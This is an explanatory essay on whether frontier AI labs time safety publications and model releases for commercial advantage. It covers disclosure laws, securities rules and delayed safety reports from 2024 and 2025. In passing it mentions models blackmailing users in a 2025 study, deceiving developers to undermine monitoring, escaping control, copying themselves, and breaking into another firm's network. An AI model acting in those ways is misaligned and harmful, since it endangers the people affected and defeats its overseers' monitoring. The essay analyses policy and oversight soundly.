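# Are safety publications and model releases at frontier AI labs timed for commercial advantage?

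## The claim, and four explanations of a shared date

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general AI models. They sell access to these models and publish research on the harm the models could do. They often release a model and safety research on the same day or in the same week. Critics see this as strategic timing, meaning that a lab picks the date of a safety publication or model release for its effect on sales, investors, rivals or lawmakers. The labs and their defenders answer that the law, company policy or the ordinary work of releasing a model determines most of these dates.

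In April 2026 David Sacks, an investor who served as the Trump administration's top AI adviser, charged that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts out a frightening study whenever it releases a model. Anthropic had just announced that it would keep a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public, mainly because of its skill at hacking. On 10 April the podcast that Sacks co-hosts spent almost twenty minutes on the decision, under the heading "serious or marketing stunt?" (All-In Podcast, *Anthropic's $30B Ramp, Mythos Doomsday, OpenClaw Ankled, Iran War Ceasefire, Israel's Influence*, 2026). Sacks did not call the company insincere, though, and he judged the Mythos cyber findings "more on the real side".

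He had been harsher in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules by an established company so that they burden its rivals more than itself. This charge differs from the one about model releases and implies different dates. A lab that frightens people to sell a model would do so around launches, while one that wants a law passed would do so when a legislature was considering a bill, regardless of its release schedule.

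Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered his critics at length in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports him saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier labs and favour smaller competitors, for instance by exempting companies below a certain revenue or a certain spending on training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* quotes him as saying that his messaging had been "about equally balanced between risks and benefits". The point about exemptions is a substantive reply to the charge of regulatory capture. Neither point does much to address timing, since a lab could balance its messaging over a year and still publish its warnings in the weeks when it launches models.

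### Timing, sincerity and truth

Sacks's concessions matter because people arguing about this subject tend to infer the publishers' motives from the date of a finding, and then judge from those motives whether the finding is correct. But a lab can hold back a correct and honestly meant finding until launch day, or publish a mistaken one when it has nothing to sell.

Timing, sincerity and truth also require different evidence. Calendars and planning records bear on timing. Evidence of sincerity would be costly signals, which are believable because they involve sacrifices an insincere company would not make. Outsiders can judge whether a finding is true if they can repeat the test.

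Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, thinks that Anthropic's staff believe what they say about safety, and that the company's safety decisions keep suiting its business anyway. In *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, he calls this fit between mission and profit "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". His examples include a new policy of keeping customers' data for 30 days, which Anthropic explained as a protection against misuse and which Thompson expects to become useful for training. He says he sympathizes with the cynics, because Anthropic called Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public and two months later released Fable, a version of it with guardrails. Yet he found Fable impressive enough to accept that the cautious roll-out may have been justified.

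If Thompson is right, looking for hypocrisy will not settle much. A company that believes its warnings and one that merely profits from them would do many of the same things, and only a sacrifice with no business benefit would distinguish them. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram uses the fable of the boy who cried wolf to show that a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it. In his version, the boy is also selling shares in a wolf company. The wolf does eventually come in the fable, and the villagers lose their sheep even though they were right to distrust the boy.

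### From training to release

A lab first trains a model in a long run on a very large body of text and other data. It then trains the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks, which produces a series of versions. Staff, sometimes with outside specialists, test these versions for what they can do and what could go wrong.

Some of the tests come from the lab's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it looks for and what it does when it finds them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes the usual design. The lab checks whether a model could, for example, copy itself onto other computers or help a novice make a biological weapon. It uses the results to set the model's risk level, and it commits to holding back any model whose risk is too high until it has adequate safeguards. Anthropic published the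 first such framework in September 2023.

The results go into the system card, the document in which a lab reports a model's capabilities, safety tests and remaining risks. Staff can draft parts of it early, but they cannot finish it until they have tested something close to the final model. Labs usually publish the card with the model, so the public typically learns of the most alarming results on launch day, after the lab already knows them.

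NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. Testing before release also misses things. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company's warning that some capabilities may come to light only after it has deployed a model, and that it might then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense". So safety news tends to appear at a launch and in the weeks after it, when large numbers of people start using the model, and it would do so even if marketing had no influence on the timing.

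The lab does control the launch date, the emphasis, and what it tells reporters. The launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a small example. That morning TIME published an article, took it down, and restored it some hours later. The article reported that safety evaluators thought the model might help novices build biological weapons, and it quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist. Anthropic had not yet announced the model when the article first appeared, so TIME evidently had the safety story before the launch. Even when a framework requires the tests, the lab chooses whether to give an interview about them.

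### Why a lab cares about the date

Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that new models drive its customers' usage and hence its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). Wang and Soni add that valuations in the industry can change with each release.

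Timing matters more around a private funding round, because that is when investors agree on a price for the company. Anthropic's round of May 2026 valued it at $965 billion, according to Kahn. Timing matters even more around an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, because more money depends on a few weeks. Before an IPO, a company files a registration statement called an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to The New Republic, Anthropic's S-1 became public on 26 October 2026, the sale was reportedly planned for 16 November, and estimates of the company's value ran from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. At the lower estimate, a one per cent change in the price is worth $15 billion.

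Amodei denies that Anthropic engages in "safety theater", but Fortune (2025) also quotes him as saying that the company is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". Such pressure could lead a lab to advertise a danger or to keep quiet about one. It could also lead the lab to cut testing short, which would not necessarily show in the dates of its publications and releases.

### Promotion

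The most popular explanation is that warning about a model's dangers advertises its power. The full title of *The AI Mythos* (Naureckas, 2026) puts this as a sales pitch, in which a hedge fund should imagine what a product that can destroy the world could do for it. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes a routine of "scare, hype, release" and traces it to 2019, when OpenAI called its model GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Some of the people behind that announcement, including Amodei, later moved to Anthropic.

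If this is right, frightening publications would come just before or with a launch or a funding round, and more often than the release process alone would produce. They would focus on dangers that make the model look capable, such as skill at hacking, which implies skill at programming, rather than on flaws such as a tendency to invent facts. The lab would promote the findings to reporters and would soon sell a model it had called too dangerous. Frightening results that a lab publishes when it has nothing to sell would count against this explanation, as would results that make the product look bad.

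If alarm were a sales pitch, one would also expect labs to express it strongly to investors, and the evidence for that is mixed. In the draft that Wang and Soni describe, Anthropic gave about 80 of 261 pages to risk factors, compared with about 38 of 277 for SpaceX, the owner of xAI. But US law requires companies to disclose such risks, and Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies IPOs, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common. The wording is probably a better guide than the page count. The blogger thezvi, who read the public filing closely, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had played the danger down "quite a lot" and wanted to sound like a normal company. That is some evidence against alarm being a pitch to investors, though lawyers tone down the language of any prospectus. It doesn't show whether alarm works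 on customers or the press.

### Concealment

Companies have more often profited from hiding harm than from announcing it. David Michaels testified to a US House committee that cigarette manufacturers knew their product caused cancer long before the public did, and that they kept selling it by claiming the science was in dispute. The parallel with AI is only partial, since the heads of several labs talk about catastrophe in public. A lab might hide something more specific, such as a failed test or a break-in by one of its own models.

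Concealment can be tested by measuring the disclosure lag, the number of days between when a lab learns a fact and when it makes that fact public. If a lab were concealing facts, we would expect long lags, safety reports that arrive after the model goes on sale, and bad news that comes out only after a funding round closes or when an outsider is about to reveal it. Concealment would be hard to reconcile with a lab promptly reporting an embarrassing failure nobody else knew about, in a week when the report hurts the lab. A long lag proves little by itself, because an investigation takes time and a lab may need to warn victims first.

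Promotion and concealment together can explain any publication date, because a critic can call publishing before a launch advertising and waiting until afterward concealment. A critic who wants to hold both views has to say in advance which findings should come early and which late. The natural prediction is that labs publish impressive dangers early and embarrassing failures late, and the publication dates could show that this is false.

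### Obligation

Under this explanation, a rule or the work itself sets the date. The clearest example is the risk factors in an S-1, which a company must list before it sells shares. A system card is a looser example, since the lab can finish it only when the model is nearly finished.

If obligation explains the dates, safety documents should accompany minor releases as reliably as major ones, and should include routine results as well as alarming ones. If a launch is delayed, the card should be delayed too. Missing or late cards count against obligation, as does a large press effort that no rule required. A lab's own policy is also a weaker excuse than a statute, because the lab can rewrite it. Obsolete found that Anthropic had dropped an early promise to define its next level of safeguards before releasing a model at the current level, and a company spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated".

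A rule that requires the card to be published with the launch explains why the two share a date, but not why the lab chose that date.

### Coincidence

By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing new models roughly every four to six weeks, Daily Sabah reported. In September 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace itself. The timing could be a coincidence, even though it looks pointed. If a lab spaces its releases evenly, four to six weeks apart, a release will follow within ten days of a randomly chosen date between 24% and 36% of the time.

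If the timing were pure coincidence, alarming publications would fall near releases no more often than randomly chosen days do, and would come after releases as often as before them. A clear excess of publications near releases would count against coincidence. It would not establish promotion, because some publications are required at release, which also produces an excess. The more useful evidence is the dates of publications that no release required, such as essays, interviews and stand-alone studies, and any record of how a lab chose those dates.

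### A commercial reason to share safety work

Another argument is that labs gain from publishing safety research whatever the date. If ChatGPT cannot do a job for a client, Anthropic can show that Claude does it, and the client switches. But if a chatbot blackmails a client, the client may well give up on AI altogether, because such failures are rare and a rival cannot easily show that its own model is safer. A client can also retry a failed task with another product, but that does not help after a catastrophe. Each lab therefore has a stake in its rivals' safety that it does not have in their capabilities, which gives it a reason to share safety research and keep capabilities research secret.

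Anthropic's own filing supports the premise. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company warned in the filing that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation, and Anthropic's business with it, even if its own models did no harm. The argument also implies that labs will do too little safety work, because each lab pays the full cost of its own work while rivals get part of the benefit. Anthropic has said that safety work took about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July 2026. Judging whether that is too little would require some idea of the right share.

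One objection is that customers notice some safety work. A model that refuses fewer harmless requests is visibly better than its competitor, and a lab would want to keep that advantage to itself. This objection seems right for refusals but much weaker for rare and severe behaviour.

The argument gives a lab a selfish motive to publish but no reason to wait for a launch, since the sooner a warning is published, the sooner rivals can use it. It is also hard to reconcile with the promotion explanation, because if fear drives customers away from every lab, a frightening study is a poor way to promote a new product. Still, each explanation could hold for different findings. A company might pay more for a model that finds security holes nobody else has found, but it is hard to imagine one paying more for a model that might blackmail its staff. The promotion explanation therefore fits the Mythos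 findings better than it fits the blackmail study of May 2025.

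## What the labs are obliged to publish, and by when

Since 1 January 2026, California's law on frontier AI has required a large lab that releases a new frontier model to publish a summary of its safety findings by the same day. This makes the argument that labs disclose out of duty much stronger. An outsider can't infer a motive from the shared date, because the lab had to publish by then whether or not it wanted the attention. The European Union requires a report to its regulator on a similar schedule, and New York's version of the California rule takes effect on 1 January 2027.

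This defence applies only to recent cases. OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 and Anthropic's May 2025 blackmail study both predate these laws. Before the laws, a lab that published safety results at launch was following its own policy or habit.

### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and imposes heavier duties on companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Those companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card that contains this information is enough. Companies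 may redact passages to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions.

To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A lab that offers a model to a few dozen chosen customers therefore probably has to publish a report, but a lab that only uses it internally does not. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model contributes, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

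Under that second definition, SB 53 requires a lab to write about biological weapons and loss of control, but not about invented facts or bias. The statute therefore partly explains why safety documents dwell on catastrophe. It doesn't explain an alarming tone, because the lab must also report reassuring results on these subjects.

California requires labs to report only a narrow set of safety incidents. A lab must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the lab has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts if it undermines monitoring, happens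 outside a test designed to provoke it, and materially raises catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's servers and did a few million dollars of damage but hurt nobody, the lab would probably not have to report it to California unless the model had also deceived the lab in this way.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the full statute in a database of AI laws, caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. That maximum is about a millionth of Anthropic's valuation in May 2026. A fine that small seems unlikely to change a launch date, though a public lawsuit might.

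SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban covers exaggeration as well as concealment, so a lab that knowingly invented a catastrophic danger to promote a model would be breaking the law. A critic who believes this has happened could take the evidence to the attorney general.

### Europe

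According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2025 as the date the rules start to apply to new models, and 2 August 2026 as the date the European Commission can start enforcing them.

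The deadlines are in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting call the Code "a voluntary tool" and say they expected the systemic-risk rules to bind only 5 to 15 companies. A lab can refuse to sign and prove in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signing is easier, according to CSET, because regulators will assume that a lab that follows the Code complies.

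A lab that signs the Code must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. The report is much fuller than California's and contains all the relevant test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and an outline of how the lab plans to develop the model over the next six months. The lab may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter interim report without delay and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. The Code says this allowance is meant "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model". The drafters evidently expected that a lab might be ready to sell a model before it had finished the report.

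The public is entitled to much less. The lab must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the Code sets no deadline. If the model is no riskier than one that has already passed assessment, the lab doesn't have to publish one. European law therefore does little to explain why alarming findings reach newspapers on launch day.

The Code is stricter than California on incidents. Once a lab becomes aware that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The news service MLex (2025) noted that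 the Commission issued a template for these reports in November 2025. But the law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* lists the criteria for reporting an incident among the Code's unanswered questions, so a lab keeps some discretion over whether the reporting period has begun.

The AI Act's penalties are the only ones here that could hurt a large lab. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with a turnover of $10 billion could face a fine of up to $300 million.

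### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Much of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's law word for word, including the transparency report and the definition of a critical safety incident. The main difference is that New York requires faster reporting. A lab has 72 hours from the moment it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot gain time by investigating slowly.

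In all three places, labs report incidents to officials. California and New York exempt these reports from their public records laws. Each state will instead produce an annual summary without names, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. The law therefore mostly leaves labs free to choose when the public hears about an incident such as a break-in, even if they meet every reporting deadline.

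The table sets out the main duties, with those under securities law and the labs' voluntary promises, which come next.

| Rule and date | Document and trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, from 1 January 2026 | Transparency report, on deploying a new or substantially modified model | Before or at deployment | Public | Up to $1 million per violation |
| SB 53 | Report of a critical safety incident, on discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | State emergency office; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority | Same |
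| SB 53 | Revised safety framework with reasons, after a material change | 30 days | Public | Same |
| SB 53 | Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the lab sets | State emergency office, in confidence | Same |
| EU AI Act and Code, from 2 August 2025 (enforcement from 2 August 2026) | Model Report, on placing a model on the market | Same day, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
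| EU AI Act and Code | Report of a serious incident, on learning of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Same |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Transparency report, as in California | Before or at deployment | Public | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| RAISE Act | Report of a critical safety incident, on reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority | Same |
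| Securities Act of 1933 | S-1 with risk factors, before an IPO | Public at least 15 days before the company's presentations to investors | Public | Lawsuits by buyers; action by the SEC |
| Securities Exchange Act of 1934 | Form 8-K, after certain events at a listed company | Usually four business days | Public | Action by the SEC; lawsuits by investors |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Report on a significant new model | No fixed number of days | Public | None |
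| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Safety framework | By the Paris summit of February 2025 | Public | None |

### Selling shares

US securities law limits what a company can say while it prepares to sell shares to the public. Under the Securities Act, a company may not offer shares to the public before it files a registration statement, and the SEC counts publicity that raises interest in the shares as an offer. After filing, the company may circulate its prospectus and meet investors, but most other written promotion has to wait until the SEC declares the registration effective. Lawyers call this entire period the quiet period and usually extend it to 25 days after trading begins. When Playboy ran an interview with Google's founders just before the company's 2004 IPO, Google added the text to its prospectus to limit the legal risk.

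Rule 135 lets a company announce a planned offering in a notice that gives little more than its name, the kind of shares and the rough timing. Anthropic issued one on 1 June 2026, saying that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, that it had not yet set the price or number of shares, and that the offering would depend on market conditions.

None of this stops a lab from publishing safety work. Rule 169 exempts factual business information that a company regularly releases to people such as customers and suppliers, if the timing, manner and form match its past practice. System cards seem to fit this exemption well, while an essay on the future of AI fits it badly but needs an exemption only if it amounts to an offer of shares. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026), a post on an engineer's blog, points out that three days after the notice Anthropic published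 a report in which it urged the world to keep the option of slowing AI down. According to the same report, Anthropic's own model was writing more than 80% of the code the company shipped, which an investor could easily take as good news.

Because the exemption depends on past practice, a company that is about to list has a legal reason to keep publishing at its usual pace. It could lose the exemption if it suddenly began a campaign. A lab that goes on issuing safety reports as before during its quiet period is doing what its lawyers would advise, so the timing is weak evidence about motive in either direction, and a sharp change of pace would be more informative.

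The law encourages warnings in the S-1 itself. If a company misstates or omits a material fact, people who bought the shares can sue for their losses without proving that it meant to deceive them, and the legal protection for listed companies' forecasts does not cover IPOs. Omitting a warning could cost the company billions, so it has reason to include even needless ones, which add only a few lines. The risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 are therefore weak evidence of whether the company uses fear to sell. A company can also get into legal trouble for describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility, which gives a lab with an undisclosed incident a good reason to disclose it before the sale.

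A listed company, as Anthropic would become through its IPO, must publish an annual report, three quarterly reports and a Form 8-K after certain events, including a cyberattack on the company that it judges material. A break-in by the company's own model at another firm doesn't clearly qualify. The US has no general rule that a listed company must announce important news at once. But under Regulation FD, a company that tells analysts or large shareholders something material has to tell everyone. A listed lab would therefore find it harder to brief investors privately about an unreleased model, so it may make some announcements earlier than a private company would.

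### Promises the labs made themselves

Before the statutes, the labs had made only voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would publish reports on the capabilities, limits and safety testing of significant new models. The promise set no deadline, so a lab could publish its report after the launch and still claim to have kept the promise. Some system cards in 2025 were published weeks after their models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits that they would set themselves.

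Anthropic had made a similar pledge in its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, to pause development if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to keep them safe. On 24 February 2026 it published version 3.0 without that pledge. Tech Trenches describes the replacement as a set of "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world is no safer if one lab stops while the others continue at full speed, and he presented the change as a renewed commitment to safety.

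Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, saw it as a message to customers that Anthropic was "open for business". In her view, the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used in its marketing but that no longer served its interests. She also objects that the policy was too narrow, because Anthropic concentrated from the beginning on future catastrophes and neglected the harm that chatbots already do, for instance through ordinary errors. The same objection applies to SB 53 and RAISE, given how they define catastrophic risk.

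Kaplan's reasoning holds up if the danger comes mainly from whichever lab is furthest ahead. It is less convincing for dangers that a lab's own model adds, since a pause would at least remove those. Even if he is right, the pledge was a credible signal only because keeping it might have hurt Anthropic, and Anthropic withdrew it when keeping it began to look damaging. Outsiders now have less reason to accept "our policy required it" as an explanation for a date.

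The date of the rewrite doesn't fit either suspicion neatly. Anthropic closed a $30 billion funding round on 12 February, twelve days before the rewrite. Investors had no obvious reason to mind the company dropping a promise to stop work, so it had no obvious reason to hide the change from them until the round closed. If the rewrite was meant to show that Anthropic was open for business, as Khlaaf thinks, it would have been more useful before the round. Tech Trenches sets the policy's history beside the company's rising valuation but declines to infer a motive from the sequence, which seems right.

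SB 53 and RAISE have since given safety frameworks some legal force, because a large lab can be fined for not following its own. Both laws also let the lab change its framework, including by withdrawing commitments, without being fined, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### One release, day by day

Suppose a large lab releases a new frontier model worldwide on Monday 1 March 2027, when all three sets of rules are in force. The lab has signed the EU Code, and its shares trade in New York.

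| Document | Status | Date | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on catastrophic risk, usually inside the system card | Must appear by launch day | 1 March at the latest | Public |
| Model Report, full or interim | Must arrive by launch day | 1 March | AI Office |
| Full Model Report, if the lab sent an interim one | May come later | 22 March at the latest | AI Office |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Run on their own schedule | Normally every three months | California and New York officials |
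| Updated Model Report, if this is still among the lab's most capable models | May come later | About 1 September, with some exceptions | AI Office |
| Public summary of the Model Report | Only where necessary | No set date | Public |
| System card chapters on matters other than catastrophic risk | Not required by these rules | The lab's choice | Public |
| Stand-alone studies, essays, interviews and press briefings | Nobody requires them | The lab's choice | Public |

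Suppose the lab learns on 10 March that its model has broken into a retailer's network. Nobody is hurt, and the damage is far below a billion dollars. If the breach is serious, the lab must tell the AI Office by 15 March. It probably doesn't have to report the breach to California or New York, and none of the three AI laws requires it to tell the public, so the lab chooses the date of any public statement.

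As the example shows, the law leaves most of the timing to the lab. The deadline for the transparency report depends on the launch date, which the lab chooses. The law also allows the lab to publish its findings a month before anyone can buy the model, but a lab that did so would be choosing to create alarm before a sale.

A lab has even more freedom over models that it uses only internally. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, find that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what a lab should disclose about these models. They propose that labs describe the models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, but share sensitive details only with regulators and trusted outsiders. Until such a rule exists, a lab can use a powerful model internally for months and choose when to tell the public.

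The obligation to publish is therefore a good explanation for a system card that comes out with a model in 2026, and a fair test of strategic timing would leave such cards out. Obligation doesn't explain much about the timing of almost everything else critics complain about.

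## Late safety reports and withheld research, 2024 and 2025

Sacks complains that labs publish alarming findings just when they launch a model. In 2024 and 2025, outsiders more often complained that safety reports came late or never came. OpenAI, Google and xAI each released a leading model weeks or months before publishing its safety report, and OpenAI released one model with no report. No law yet set a deadline for these reports, so the labs could choose when to publish them.

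### GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference, where it usually presents its new AI products. Google had announced the conference date weeks earlier.

The fullest account of the testing is a Washington Post investigation, which the Sun Journal reprinted. The Post's four anonymous sources were three people familiar with the matter and a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks. They agree that OpenAI's leaders set a launch date in May and that the testers had to work to that date.

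The team member said he realized in April that time would be short and went to the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the last weeks before the launch, the team held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the internal group that reviews risk results to expect little time for the review. The tests took one week. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports nine days, but the difference may only be in how the days were counted.

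OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and one of the Post's sources complained that this was before anyone knew whether the model was safe. The fallback plan is more informative than the party, because it meant that a bad result would have changed the version OpenAI launched but not the launch date. The plan was still a sensible precaution, since it gave OpenAI something safer to ship.

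OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. She said it had held back some multimedia features for more safety work, and she promised more time for testing in future. The preparedness team member thought a week was enough to complete the tests but admitted that the schedule had been "squeezed". The employees who complained had expected the model to pass but objected to the rushed process. Nobody has claimed that OpenAI knew of a danger and launched anyway.

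It seems more likely that OpenAI chose 13 May to upstage Google than that the timing was a coincidence, but the only evidence is the date itself, since none of the Post's sources explained why the leaders wanted it. May 2024 had 23 working days, so a date drawn at random from that month would have fallen on the eve of Google's conference about 4% of the time. That figure makes coincidence look less likely than it was, because people would have found a launch on the day of the conference, or on the Friday before, just as pointed.

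The system card followed on 8 August, 87 days after the launch. Until then the public had little more than OpenAI's statement at launch that the model scored no higher than "medium" in any risk category OpenAI tracked. If the main tests took a week, they don't explain a gap of almost three months. The features OpenAI had held back may explain some of the delay, because a full card had to cover them. The card also appeared 27 days after the Post's story, which the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) covered on 12 July. Bad publicity could have led OpenAI to publish the card sooner, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

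### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rival models on standard benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The newsletter Transformer pointed out that the announcement did not contain the word "safety". On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that more safety information was "forthcoming" (*Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025).

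Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It was six or eight pages long by different counts and had only a brief section on safety tests. Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests on 28 April, 34 days after the release. A longer technical report seems to have followed in late June.

Google's defence was that the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who runs the Gemini product, told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google had already run its safety tests. She said Google uses experimental releases to give a model to a limited audience, collect feedback and improve the model, and publishes the card with the production version. But TIME pointed out that a few days earlier Google had opened the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, and had said it wanted to reach more people "asap".

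The defence has some merit, because a trial release reveals problems and a card for a model that will change within weeks soon goes out of date. These are reasons to publish a short provisional card on the first day, much as the EU's Code now lets a lab send regulators an interim report, but they are poor reasons to publish nothing. A release also isn't limited if every free user can use the model.

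In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety results on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers and say when they tested (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. Whether the late card broke them is arguable, because none of them set a deadline.

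The lawmakers' complaint about outside testers is stronger. Google had promised at Seoul to explain what part, if any, governments played in its risk assessments. In April it did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government had tested the model. In August it told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute only after releasing it, so any testing there can't have influenced the decision to release.

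Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, gave two possible reasons for the late and meagre card (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google might not have finished its testing before the release, or it might have finished and adopted a new policy of withholding the results until the full launch. Google's own statements support the second reason, but outsiders could not check them.

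Google found that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking without becoming dangerous, a result that was not especially embarrassing. If signs of danger help sell models, an official finding that the new model was a much better hacker was nearly ideal material for a launch. Google left it out of the announcement and put it in a technical document a month later. That is good evidence that Google, at least, was not using fear to promote this model.

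### Other releases in 2025

OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. It published the safety report 22 days later, by TIME's count. On 14 April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model", although the company advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o. xAI released Grok 4 in July. TIME wrote at the end of August that no safety report had appeared, but xAI's model card seems to be dated 20 August.

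| Release | Date | First safety report | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | Late February 2025 | 22 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 days |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Probably 20 August 2025 | About six weeks |
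| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Same day | 0 days |

Journalists write about late reports more than punctual ones, so the table shows how long the delays could be but is weak evidence of how common they were. The reports also varied in length. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's for Gemini, while Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, was 120 pages long. In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) feared that the backlash against Anthropic's card would lead other labs to disclose less.

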